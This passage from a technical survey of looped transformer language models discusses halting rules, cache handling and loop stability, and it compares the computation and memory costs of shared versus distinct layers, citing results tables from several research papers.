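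With a maximum of two loops, the expert-choice version averaged 0.6 points higher than an unlooped model and used an estimated 74.5% as much computation. Both models trained on 20 billion tokens. The design also changes what the model caches, so the routing may not account for all of the gain.

When tokens stop at different depths, attention can lack some of the keys and values it needs. Suppose the token "Paris" stops after two loops and a later token runs for four. On its third and fourth loops, the later token needs keys and values for "Paris" from the same depth, but these were never computed. Huginn reuses the ones from loop two. Mixture-of-Recursions has a cache that leaves "Paris" out on those loops, so on each loop a token can attend only to tokens that also reached that loop.

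The choice between hiding missing entries and reusing the last ones can determine whether stopping early is worthwhile. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) tested both policies on a 370-million-parameter model that stopped after about three of eight loops, and compared it with a looped model that had no halting rule and ran equally long. The halting model was worse at predicting text by 0.035 bits per byte when it hid the missing entries, and better by 0.020 when it reused the last ones. It had not been trained with entries hidden, and a model trained that way might cope better.

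### Right answers that the rule misses

When a halting model gives a wrong answer, the stopping rule may have ended the loop at the wrong time, or no loop may have produced the right answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases with *oracle accuracy*, which counts a problem as solved if any loop gives the correct answer. No real system can stop this way, because it would have to know the answer already. The measure is most useful when answers are long and must be exactly right, because on a yes-or-no question a model that changed its answer once would always count as correct.

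Kuo and colleagues trained small looped transformers on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols. Dyck-1 strings have a nested structure. In Unique Set, the model lists the distinct symbols in order of first appearance. Each cell gives oracle accuracy, then accuracy with the model's actual stopping rule, in per cent.

| Task | Always 20 loops | One loop per symbol | Same, varied by up to 5 in training | Learned stopping |
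| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
| Unique Set | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copying | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

The model that always runs 20 loops reaches the right answer at some loop on 66.1% of the Unique Set problems, but has it at loop 20 on only 24.4%. Varying the loop count in training closes most of this gap on every task, because the model learns to give the same answer over a range of loops, so the exact stopping point matters less.

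The model in the last column learns its own distribution of stopping times by reinforcement learning, and it gets a higher reward when the loop it chose has a lower error. It does best on three tasks. On copying, it seldom misses a right answer that one of its loops produces, but its loops produce fewer right answers than those of any other version. On more than half of the addition problems, no loop gives the right answer, so a better stopping rule can't help with those.

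### What learned gates get wrong

The average number of loops implied by the exit probabilities can be a poor guide to how long a model runs. In the worked example above, the average is 2.5 loops, but a threshold of 0.9 would make the model run all four. Wu and colleagues found the same effect in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which they trained on a mixture of the states from all eight loops, much as Adaptive Computation Time does. The gates' exit probabilities implied an average of fewer than four loops, but with a threshold of 0.9 the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9.

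Lowering the threshold didn't solve the problem, because these models had never learned to predict from a single loop's state. Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, made each state usable, but tokens still averaged more than six loops at a threshold of 5%. Training mainly improved the loops that the gate already favoured. Only a strong penalty that encouraged early stopping brought the average down to about three.

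*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* attributes the problem to this double role, in which the gate decides both when to stop and how much each loop learns. Its main experiments use arithmetic modulo 23 with at most six loops. One model was trained with fixed weights that favoured early loops, and it stopped when its best answer was far enough ahead of the second best. It reached 98% accuracy with an average of 1.5 loops. A model with a learned linear gate and the same preference for early loops needed 2.8 loops to reach 95% and never got to 98%. New gates trained on frozen versions of both kinds of model worked well on the model trained with fixed weights but brought no improvement on the other, so the weakness lay in the states that joint training had produced.

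Ouro's gate does better against simple rules. In 12 comparisons, covering two model sizes and six benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven, but did both in only three. Several of the differences were small.

Which method saves more loops can also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would still change, choosing thresholds that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on development questions. On new questions, the gate saved more loops, 35.9% against 33.7%, but five of the six thresholds chosen this way lost more than a point of accuracy. When Pagadala also required a cautious upper estimate of the loss to stay below one point, the classifier saved more, 23.9% against 18.6%. The classifier showed no clear advantage over comparing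 successive outputs, and on Social IQa, a benchmark it wasn't trained on, it lost 3.3 points by stopping too early.

Tuning a rule for each task seems to work better. *RecurTrace* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a separate gate and threshold for each of five benchmarks. It matched or beat the best fixed loop count on every benchmark, using an average of 1.1 to 2.8 loops. But no stopping rule can work unless the model's output is usable after an early loop. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Nanbeige-4.2-3B, which normally runs two loops, scored zero when stopped after one.

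### Changing the size of each step

Another way to save loops is to make each one do more. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers*, multiply each loop's change to the hidden state by an adjustable step size `s_k`:

```
h_{k+1} = h_k + s_k · (F(h_k, x) - h_k)
```

An ordinary loop has a step size of 1. The TAPS scheduler raises the step size when recent changes to the state point in a consistent direction and lowers it when they largely cancel out. For example, the next step gets larger if a number in the state changes by +1 twice in a row, and smaller if it changes by +1 and then −1. The scheduler works without the right answer and can be used on models that have already finished training.

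The table shows accuracy in per cent without retraining. The puzzle solver is the Tiny Recursive Model, and the language scores are averages over MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Model and test | Step size 1 | Always 0.8 | Always 1.2 | Best of six TAPS variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle solver, Sudoku | 89.7 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Puzzle solver, mazes | 78.8 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
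| Ouro 1.4B | 61.1 | 53.0 | 32.9 | 62.9 |
| Huginn | 38.9 | 38.7 | 32.8 | 39.2 |

Most of the gains are half a point or less, and picking the best of six variants inflates them slightly. Ouro's larger gain comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 51.8% to 59.0%. Zhu and colleagues reported 78.9% for the same model on that test, so the effect may depend on the test setup. Ouro also does much worse than Huginn when every step is 20% too small, perhaps because Ouro trained with a fixed number of loops for most of its run, while Huginn trained with a random number.

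The scheduler helps more if training also discourages fluctuating updates. Together, they let the maze solver reach its original accuracy 1.56 times as fast, though the new training alone, with ordinary steps, made it 1.25 times as fast.

TAPS can also serve as a halting rule, stopping when recent steps are small and the prediction has stopped changing. On Sudoku-Extreme, it solved 91.2% of puzzles and gave harder ones more computation. A method that waits for the state to reach a fixed point solved 91.1% with 4.7 times as much computation. The advantage appears mainly at high accuracy, because the rule needs a long enough record of past updates to detect that an answer has settled.

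## When more loops fail to help or do harm

A stopping rule can only select from the states a loop produces, and those states often get worse after enough loops. The state may grow without limit, lose information about the problem, swing back and forth, settle on a wrong answer or move away from a right one. A loop over a single number can show how the first three happen.

### Fifty loops with one number

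```
h_{t+1} = a·h_t + b·x
```

Here `h` is the state, `x` is the problem, and `a` and `b` are fixed parameters. Suppose the loop runs twice from different starting states. Both runs add the same `b·x`, so each loop multiplies the difference between their states by `a`. After 50 loops, the difference is about 0.5% of its original size (0.9^50) if `a` is 0.9, and about 117 times its original size if `a` is 1.1.

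A fixed point `h*` satisfies `h* = a·h* + b·x`, so `h* = b·x / (1 - a)`, which is `10·b·x` when `a` is 0.9. The table shows some runs with `x` = 1.

| a | b | Start | After 1 loop | After 10 loops | After 50 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.60 | 2.39 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 4.50 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 116 |
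| 1.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.60 | 14.6 | 703 |

The first two runs start from different states and approach the same fixed point, 1. That value depends on `x`, so the state loses information about where it started but keeps information about the problem. The third run has no input injection because `b` is 0, so the problem can enter only through the starting state, and little of it remains after 50 loops. With `a` = 1.1, the formula still gives a fixed point, at −1, but a state that starts anywhere else moves away from it.

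A negative `a` makes the state oscillate. With `a` = −1 and `b` = 0.1, a state that starts at 5 alternates between 5 and −4.9 forever, so the answer depends on whether the number of loops is odd or even.

In a real network, the state is a long list of numbers and a matrix `A` replaces `a`. The matrix has several multipliers, called eigenvalues, and the largest of their absolute values is the spectral radius. If the spectral radius is below 1, all differences eventually shrink toward zero and the fixed point is `(I - A)^(-1)·B·x`. But a difference can first grow for a few loops when one number in the state feeds strongly into another.

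Transformer layers are also nonlinear, so this test applies only near a fixed point, where the Jacobian `J` (the same `J` as in HRM's gradient) replaces `A`. A nonlinear loop may have no fixed point, or several. For example, with `x` = 0.1, the loop `h_{t+1} = tanh(2·h_t + x)`, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, settles at 0.97 if the state starts at 0.5 and at −0.95 if it starts at −0.5. Both end states are stable. If a positive state means "yes" and the right answer is yes, the second run settles on a wrong answer that more loops will never correct, even though the loop receives the problem every time.

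### Ouro beyond four loops

Ouro's developers settled on four loops for most of its training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Ouro model with two, four and eight loops on five sets of maths problems. They also tested a version they had fine-tuned on written maths solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

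| Model and test | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B, GSM8K | 76.9 | 75.2 | 58.2 |
| Ouro 1.4B, MATH500 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 40.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B, average of five sets | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Fine-tuned Ouro, average of five sets | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |

Going from four loops to eight doubled the computation in the core and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 17 points. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy at four loops but made it fall more steeply beyond four.

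Accuracy declines much more slowly with extra loops when the answer is a single token and errors can't build up over a written solution. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked the larger Ouro model for the output of logic circuits, where guessing scores 50%. It got 64.2% right with four loops and 58.3% with 32.

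Some of the lost accuracy may come from models failing to finish their responses. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes a looped model that assigned lower probability to complete reference solutions when run beyond its trained depth. However, the probability it assigned to the final answers in those solutions stayed near its highest up to eight loops. In two hand-picked examples, the model already had an answer but kept re-checking it until it reached the token limit.

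### Does a growing state cause the failure?

Transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size. To test how these affect a loop, Yang and colleagues trained a single looped layer to add four-digit numbers in four loops. When they normalised only what entered the layer's calculations, the state grew from loop to loop and accuracy eventually collapsed. When they normalised the running state itself, it stayed bounded but settled into states that gave wrong sums. Adding input and output layers around the loop made little difference.

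Viakhirev and colleagues found that a model can fail without such growth in its state. Ouro normalises its state between loops. When they removed that step from the larger model, its accuracy on the circuits fell to 5.8% after three loops and zero after four, although the state never grew to much more than twice the size it had after the first loop. The model's predictions first spread over almost the whole vocabulary, but by loop 32 they had concentrated on a token that wasn't one of the two possible answers.

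They then trained small models from scratch on similar circuits, with four loops and 16 runs per design. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Loops in test | State normalised between loops | Not normalised between loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71.3 | 94.8 |
| 4 | 96.3 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 99.7 |
| 16 | 61.8 | 98.1 |
| 32 | 58.4 | 93.2 |

The models in the last column did better at every loop count, even though their state grew almost fivefold. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that growth can steady a loop, because each update becomes smaller relative to the state, but they did not measure the updates. Ouro's collapse has a simpler explanation, which is that its last layer and output layer had learned to process normalised states. A growing state is therefore a warning sign in some designs and harmless in others.

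### Supplying the problem again

Input injection, which gives the model the prompt again on every loop, is the obvious remedy when the state loses information about the problem. Bansal and colleagues used the same method, which they called "recall", in maze networks. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares five models that receive the prompt only at the start, including four versions of Ouro, with three that receive it on every loop, including Huginn. The researchers added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. When the noise was four times as large as the state, all the models without injection wrote broken or unrelated text, often fluent but about a different problem. The models with injection were largely unaffected even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state.

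That test favours models with input injection, because the noise never touches the copy of the prompt they receive on each loop and their training starts every loop from random numbers. Input injection may also not be the reason Huginn stays stable over extra loops, because Huginn was also trained with random loop counts. Its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 loops and never fell after levelling off, while the smaller Ouro dropped from 60.5% to 58.0% when run for six loops.

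*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changed only how the loop receives its input. Its Attractor Models use an ordinary transformer to draft a state, then refine that draft in a loop until it stops changing. Supplying the draft on every loop, rather than only at the start, raised the share of tokens that settled within the allowed number of loops from 12.4% to 99.7% and lowered perplexity from 51.9 to 34.1. This is strong evidence that input injection helps a loop settle, though it can still settle on a wrong answer.

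### Larger puzzle models that collapse

Making a recursive model larger can do more harm than running it for too long. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared two sizes of the Tiny Recursive Model with two sizes of their own puzzle solver. Their solver uses the same deep supervision but searches for a fixed point in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
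| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRM | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attractor Model | 7M | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Attractor Model | 27M | 91.4 | 93.1 |

Size alone can't explain the two zeros, because HRM also has 27 million parameters and scores 55.0% and 74.5%. Overfitting is also a doubtful explanation, since doubling TRM's layers lowered its score by only eight points in Jolicoeur-Martineau's test. Training may have broken down at the larger size. The Attractor Model avoids the collapse but is much worse than TRM at seven million parameters, so searching for a fixed point doesn't improve results at every size.

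*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) shows overfitting more clearly, using a control that was missing from the TRM paper. A network with 42 distinct layers solved 93.8% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of new ones. A network with two layers repeated 21 times solved 94.5% of the training puzzles and 32.6% of new ones. Both networks executed 42 layers without deep supervision, so the improvement on new puzzles came from sharing layers.

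### Rounding errors that repeat

Engineers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16, so every number has to be rounded. In a loop, the same layers can make the same rounding error on each pass.

In the one-number loop, if rounding adds a constant error `e` on every loop, the fixed point moves by `e / (1 - a)`, or `10·e` when `a` is 0.9. Errors in random directions would largely cancel out.

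Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* on TRM, which runs each of its layers 336 times on each Sudoku puzzle. They rounded both the parameters and the vectors passed between layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Number format | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| 8-bit, one scale for all the numbers in a layer's input | 84.0 | 83.6 |
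| 4-bit, one scale for all the numbers in a layer's input | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| 4-bit, a separate scale for every 32 numbers | 80.1 | 84.7 |

With 8-bit numbers, the model's state drifted from the full-precision run at first and then moved back towards it. With coarser 4-bit numbers, its outputs moved further from the full-precision run's with each step, and the model got only about a quarter of the Sudoku cells right. The error pointed in almost exactly the same direction each time. Mazes were less affected, probably because they settle in about three steps.

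A shared scale has to cover the largest number in the list, which leaves few distinct values for the small ones. Giving each group of 32 numbers its own scale fixes most of this and adds only a quarter of a bit per number. Running the model several times with noise and choosing among the results raised full-precision accuracy to 95.0% but left the coarse 4-bit model at zero, because all its runs had the same bias.

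Repetition makes the damage worse but isn't its only cause. A version that reused its layers one-seventh as much still completed only 1.6% of the puzzles in the coarse format, though it got 54% of cells right. The model from *Equilibrium Reasoners*, which relies even more on settling into a stable state, fell from 86.4% to 0.01%. Finer scales raised this to 82.3%, and to 89.1% with four times as many steps.

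### Limiting how much of the old state survives

Parcae, a looped language model by Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, builds the stability condition into the network. They write a loop as:

```
h_{t+1} = A·h_t + B·e + R(h_t, e)
```

`e` is the output of the input layers, and `R` is everything the transformer layers add. Without `R`, this is the recurrence from the start of the section. In designs that simply add the input to the state, `A` is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. Huginn learns `A` with no limit on its spectral radius. When Prairie and colleagues trained models like Huginn, the learned `A` had a spectral radius of 1 or more in the runs that broke down.

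Like Lu and colleagues' world model, Parcae multiplies each number in the state by a learned factor between 0 and 1. It computes the factor as `exp(-c)` with a positive `c`. Across five learning rates, the unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest, the model with a normalised state at the two lowest, and Parcae at all five.

The factors don't limit `R` or make every loop count usable. In a small model trained with an average of eight loops, the constraint alone gave a prediction loss of 2.97 with eight loops but 8.99 with one. Drawing a separate loop count for each training text cut the one-loop loss to 3.38. Running more loops than the training average brought almost no gain.

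### Taking smaller steps

Damping uses a step size below 1, so each loop keeps part of the old state. For the loop that alternates between 5 and −4.9, averaging the old and new states would bring it to its fixed point in one step. Damping can't make a loop with an `a` of 1.1 stable, but it slows the growth.

The *Rectified Looped Transformer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed schedule for this. With `K` loops, loop `k`, counting from 0, moves the state `1/(K - k)` of the way to the core's new output. With eight loops, the fractions are 1/8, 1/7 and so on up to 1. If the core keeps giving the same output, the state reaches it in eight equal steps. With `a` = 1.1 and 50 loops, a starting difference would grow about 1.6-fold under this schedule instead of 117-fold.

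Li and colleagues trained two language models, one damped and one undamped, with eight loops each, and changed the number of loops after training. They measured perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection, and average accuracy over ten benchmarks.

| Loops in test | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, damped | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, damped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 21.6 | 13.9 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
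| 4 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 44.4 | 43.5 |
| 32 | 57.7 | 17.7 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

The damping schedule makes the model less sensitive to the loop count, but it doesn't make extra loops improve the answers. It prevents most of the harm at 32 loops, though the damped model is still worse there than at eight. At four and eight loops, the ordinary model is about a point more accurate on the benchmarks than the damped one, despite its worse perplexity.

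### Training on many loop counts

Yang and colleagues trained models on an addition task with random loop counts, as was done for Huginn. This preserved accuracy well beyond the trained range in models that normalised only the layer's input, although the state kept drifting. Models that normalised the running state sometimes failed to learn the task at all.

The STARS training method combines random loop counts with a penalty on the estimated spectral radius of the Jacobian. It reached 100% on addition at every loop count tested. After fine-tuning with STARS, Ouro averaged 74.2% on the five maths sets with four loops and 65.6% with eight. This 8.6-point drop is about half as large as the drop after ordinary fine-tuning, but it occurred even though STARS had trained Ouro with up to 16 loops.

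### Training towards a fixed point

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, have no set number of loops. The output is whatever state the layers leave unchanged, and a numerical solver searches for that state. Training can use the fixed-point gradient that HRM approximates, so memory doesn't grow with the number of solver steps. But the search can become harder as training goes on. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that their version needed more and more solver steps.

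Attractor Models start the search from the transformer's draft instead of from zeros. At 60 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 34.1 in an average of 8.4 steps, while the deep equilibrium model of the same size reached 42.2 in 14.6 steps. In larger language models, the draft moved so close to the fixed point during training that one refinement step was enough, and using the draft alone was nearly as good. Extra loops therefore make little difference to these models, and most of the benefit comes from having the loop during training.

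Equilibrium Reasoners are puzzle solvers that keep TRM's basic loop. Huang and colleagues start each training run from a random state, then slightly damp every update and add a little noise to it, so that the model learns to reach the answer from many different states. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each maze has only one shortest path.

| Training and test | Steps | Runs per puzzle | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
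| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRM-style model | 16 | 1 | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| With random starts | 16 | 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| With random starts, noise and damping | 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| Same model, more steps | 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| Same model, more steps and runs | 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

Training never went beyond 16 steps, so this is successful depth extrapolation. On a smaller Sudoku test, accuracy kept rising to 96.1% at 1,024 steps, or about 43,000 layer executions. The new training doesn't account for all of that gain, since Baek and colleagues' unmodified TRM also improved up to 320 steps. The effect of the new training is clearest on mazes, where accuracy rose by 37 points without any extra steps.

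### Stable and wrong

A fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged, can be a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues ran Sudokus from many random starting states and found some puzzles where every stable state was wrong, so more loops can't solve them. Other puzzles had both right and wrong stable states, and for these, restarting from a new state helped more than running longer.

They also tried choosing the run whose state had changed least in its last three steps. For their own model, this worked at least as well as a majority vote and needed fewer runs. For the ordinary TRM, it could do worse than a vote, because some of the runs that changed least had settled on wrong answers. Convergence helps identify correct answers only when the model has been trained to make the two go together.

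In language models too, settling more often doesn't necessarily mean answering more accurately. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests, a looped version of OLMo settled on at least 98% of tokens, but Yang and colleagues measured only 17% to 18% accuracy on GSM8K for a model of that type. The smaller Ouro settled on 10% to 19% of tokens but scored 75.2% on GSM8K with four loops.

### How often loops repair and break answers

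Average accuracy hides changes in both directions. *SanSi* (2026) follows 9,645 questions through eight loops of a decision model:

| What happened over eight loops | Share of questions (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Right throughout | 46.7 |
| Wrong, then right from some loop on | 20.0 |
| Right, then wrong from some loop on | 6.5 |
| Switched more than once | 10.1 |
| Wrong throughout | 16.7 |

Wrong answers became right and stayed right about three times as often as right answers became wrong and stayed wrong. Even so, 11.7% of the questions were answered correctly at some loop but incorrectly at the end.

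Later loops did more harm than good in Ouro's Thinking models when Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each loop predicted the next token of a prompt. In the smaller model, later loops changed 9.1% of guesses from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right; in the larger one, the figures were 6.3% and 3.9%. The models also became overconfident, as the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew. But predicting the text of a prompt is a poor test of problem-solving, and the same small model did far better on olympiad problems with four loops than with one.

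Undoing late changes is not a good remedy. *LoopCD* (2026) examines tokens whose final choice had not been the leading one throughout the second half of 32 loops. Replacing that choice with the most frequent alternative corrected 9.9% of wrong results but made 23.9% of right results wrong. Voting across loops doesn't recover the lost answers either. In Olszowiec and colleagues' eight models, it never beat the best single loop.

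## What a loop costs and what it is worth

A loop takes the same amount of computation whether it corrects an answer or spoils it. Looping reduces the number of parameters a model needs, but training and running a model also take arithmetic, time and working memory, and looping affects each of these differently.

### Arithmetic, delay and memory

For each token, a trained transformer does about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. With `R` loops, this becomes:

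```
FLOPs per token ≈ 2 · (N_once + R · N_rec)
```

`N_once` is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, and `N_rec` is the number in the recurrent core. Attending to earlier tokens and choosing the next word add to the total.

Looping also causes delay, because each loop can't start until the previous one has finished, however many processors are available. Huginn generates 726 tokens a second with eight loops, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32. At these settings it executes 36, 68 and 132 layers per token, or about 26,000 layers a second in each case, so its speed depends almost entirely on how many layers it executes per token.

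Memory is harder to predict because a model needs it for both its parameters, which looping reduces, and its KV cache, which stores keys and values for every earlier token. In a standard design, each loop writes its own entries to the cache. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) calculates both amounts of memory for models of the same width, each handling texts of about 4,000 tokens on an 80 GB processor.

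| Model | Layers executed | Parameters (GB) | Billion FLOPs per token | Cache per text (GB) | Texts at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlooped, 20 distinct layers | 20 | 2.55 | 3.13 | 0.71 | 105 |
| 8 loops, same depth | 20 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 0.71 | 108 |
| 2 loops, same parameters | 36 | 2.57 | 5.55 | 1.28 | 58 |
| 8 loops, same parameters | 132 | 2.57 | 20.00 | 4.71 | 16 |

The model in the second row replaces distinct layers with repeated ones and keeps the depth at 20. This saves more than half the parameter memory but makes room for only three more texts, since the caches take up most of the processor's memory. The model in the last row keeps all its parameters and loops to add depth. It does more than six times the arithmetic and can serve less than a sixth as many texts. A phone that runs one short conversation at a time would benefit much more from the smaller parameter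 count than a busy server would.

Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass and needs the intermediate results of every loop it covers. Huginn backpropagates through only the last eight loops. With 32 loops, its core does the equivalent of 32 + 2 × 8 = 48 forward passes, instead of the 32 + 2 × 32 = 96 that full backpropagation would take. Even so, Geiping and colleagues put the training computation of this 3.5-billion-parameter model close to that of an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. They also note that a looped model does more arithmetic per parameter, so on large clusters the processors spend less of their time exchanging data.

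### How many distinct layers a loop replaces

If four loops of a block cost as much as four distinct blocks, it matters how close they come to being as good. Schwethelm and colleagues measured this with 116 training runs. Their unlooped model has 20 distinct layers. Their looped models have two input layers, two output layers and a core of eight, four or two layers that runs two, four or eight times, so every model executes 20 layers. They trained models of many widths at six computing budgets, the largest about 50 times the smallest, and fitted one formula to all the results:

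```
L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(-α) + B · D^(-β)
```

`L` is the error in predicting text, `D` is the number of training tokens, and `r` is the number of loops. `E` is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. `A`, `B`, `α` and `β` are fitted constants that describe how quickly more parameters and more data reduce the rest of the error. Apart from `r^φ`, this is a standard scaling law for language models.

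The exponent `φ` measures how much capacity repetition adds. At 0, `r^φ` would always be 1, so running the core again would add compute but no capacity. At 1, a core run four times would count as four distinct cores, and sharing weights would not reduce accuracy. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a core run four times is worth about 1.9 distinct cores (4^0.46), and one run eight times is worth about 2.6.

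The gain for a whole model is smaller because the input and output layers run only once. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped model with 1 billion.

At equal training computation, models that share more layers have higher loss. Compared with the unlooped model, the loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. To check whether the gap closes in larger runs, the researchers trained one pair of models with about 20 times the computation of their largest other run. The four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher.

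They then tried two changes to the looped models at the four smaller budgets. Truncated backpropagation computes gradients through only the last half of the loops. Hyperconnections carry two parallel copies of the hidden state from loop to loop and learn how to mix them.

| Training or design | φ | 4 loops are worth | 8 loops are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients through every loop | 0.46 | 1.9 blocks | 2.6 blocks |
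| Truncated gradients | 0.38 | 1.7 blocks | 2.2 blocks |
| Hyperconnections | 0.65 | 2.5 blocks | 3.9 blocks |

Truncation and hyperconnections both lowered the prediction error, so a comparison of losses alone would have favoured both. Truncation made each loop less useful, but it saved about 30% of the training computation, which allowed training on more text. The best truncated models were also wider, so they need more computation to run. Hyperconnections made the loops more useful, and at some budgets the two-loop model matched or beat the unlooped one. However, the unlooped model didn't get hyperconnections, and would probably have improved with them too.

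The exponent of 0.46 therefore comes from one training method and one set of designs, none with more than eight loops. It also describes text prediction, and other abilities may scale differently. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted separate exponents for factual knowledge and reading comprehension, both were higher than 0.46 but still below 1. On maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between the models were no larger than the variation between runs.

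### When the number of parameters is fixed

Prairie and colleagues studied how to divide extra training computation between more text and more loops when a model's parameter count can't grow, for example because it has to fit on a small device. They trained Parcae models with 140 million and 370 million parameters at several computation budgets and found that loops and text should increase together. The best average number of loops rose with the 0.40 power of the budget, and the best amount of text with the 0.78 power. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. These two factors multiply to more than ten because Parcae loops only the middle third of its layers, so 2.5 times as many loops take less than 2.5 times the computation per token.

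At every budget they tested, the best looped model predicted text better than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters and the same training computation. On Core, a collection of language tests, the results are mixed:

| Parameters | Training FLOPs (10^18) | Best loop count | Looped | Unlooped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140M | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
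| 140M | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140M | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140M | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Looped and unlooped models each do better in four comparisons, but looped models do better at the largest budget for both sizes. At that budget, the small unlooped model has been trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter, and more text would probably improve it little.

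This result is compatible with the less favourable one from Schwethelm and colleagues, whose unlooped model could use the same computation on more distinct layers. Prairie and colleagues' unlooped model had to stay small. Looping is a good use of extra computation when the alternative is training a model of fixed size on more text. The studies also differ in method, since Parcae trains with truncated gradients and varying loop counts.

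Prairie and colleagues also fitted a formula for running a trained model with `T` loops, where `μ` is the average number in training:

```
loss = floor + Z · exp(-z · T / μ)
```

Each extra loop removes a constant fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, which is roughly the loss at `T` = `μ`. Because `T` is divided by `μ`, a model trained with twice as many loops needs twice as many at test time to get equally close to its floor. Training with more loops can therefore make a model better but slower to run, which Prairie and colleagues list as a limitation.

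### Worse at text, better at maths

The strongest evidence that shared layers can beat distinct ones at equal computation is the comparison by Saunshi and colleagues described earlier. A 12-layer block run twice did better on maths word problems than a billion-parameter model with 24 distinct layers, but worse at predicting text. The researchers tested the 24-layer model and several looped models of the same depth on 19 tasks.

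The other looped models ran eight layers three times, six layers four times and four layers six times. If the exponent of 0.46 applied to them, they would count as about 13, 11 and 9 distinct layers for text prediction, compared with 16.5 for the 12-layer block. The 12-layer block, which has the maths advantage, would therefore also lose the least in text prediction. For looped models in general, Saunshi and colleagues claim only that reasoning scores come much closer to the 24-layer model's than perplexity would suggest, and are sometimes higher.

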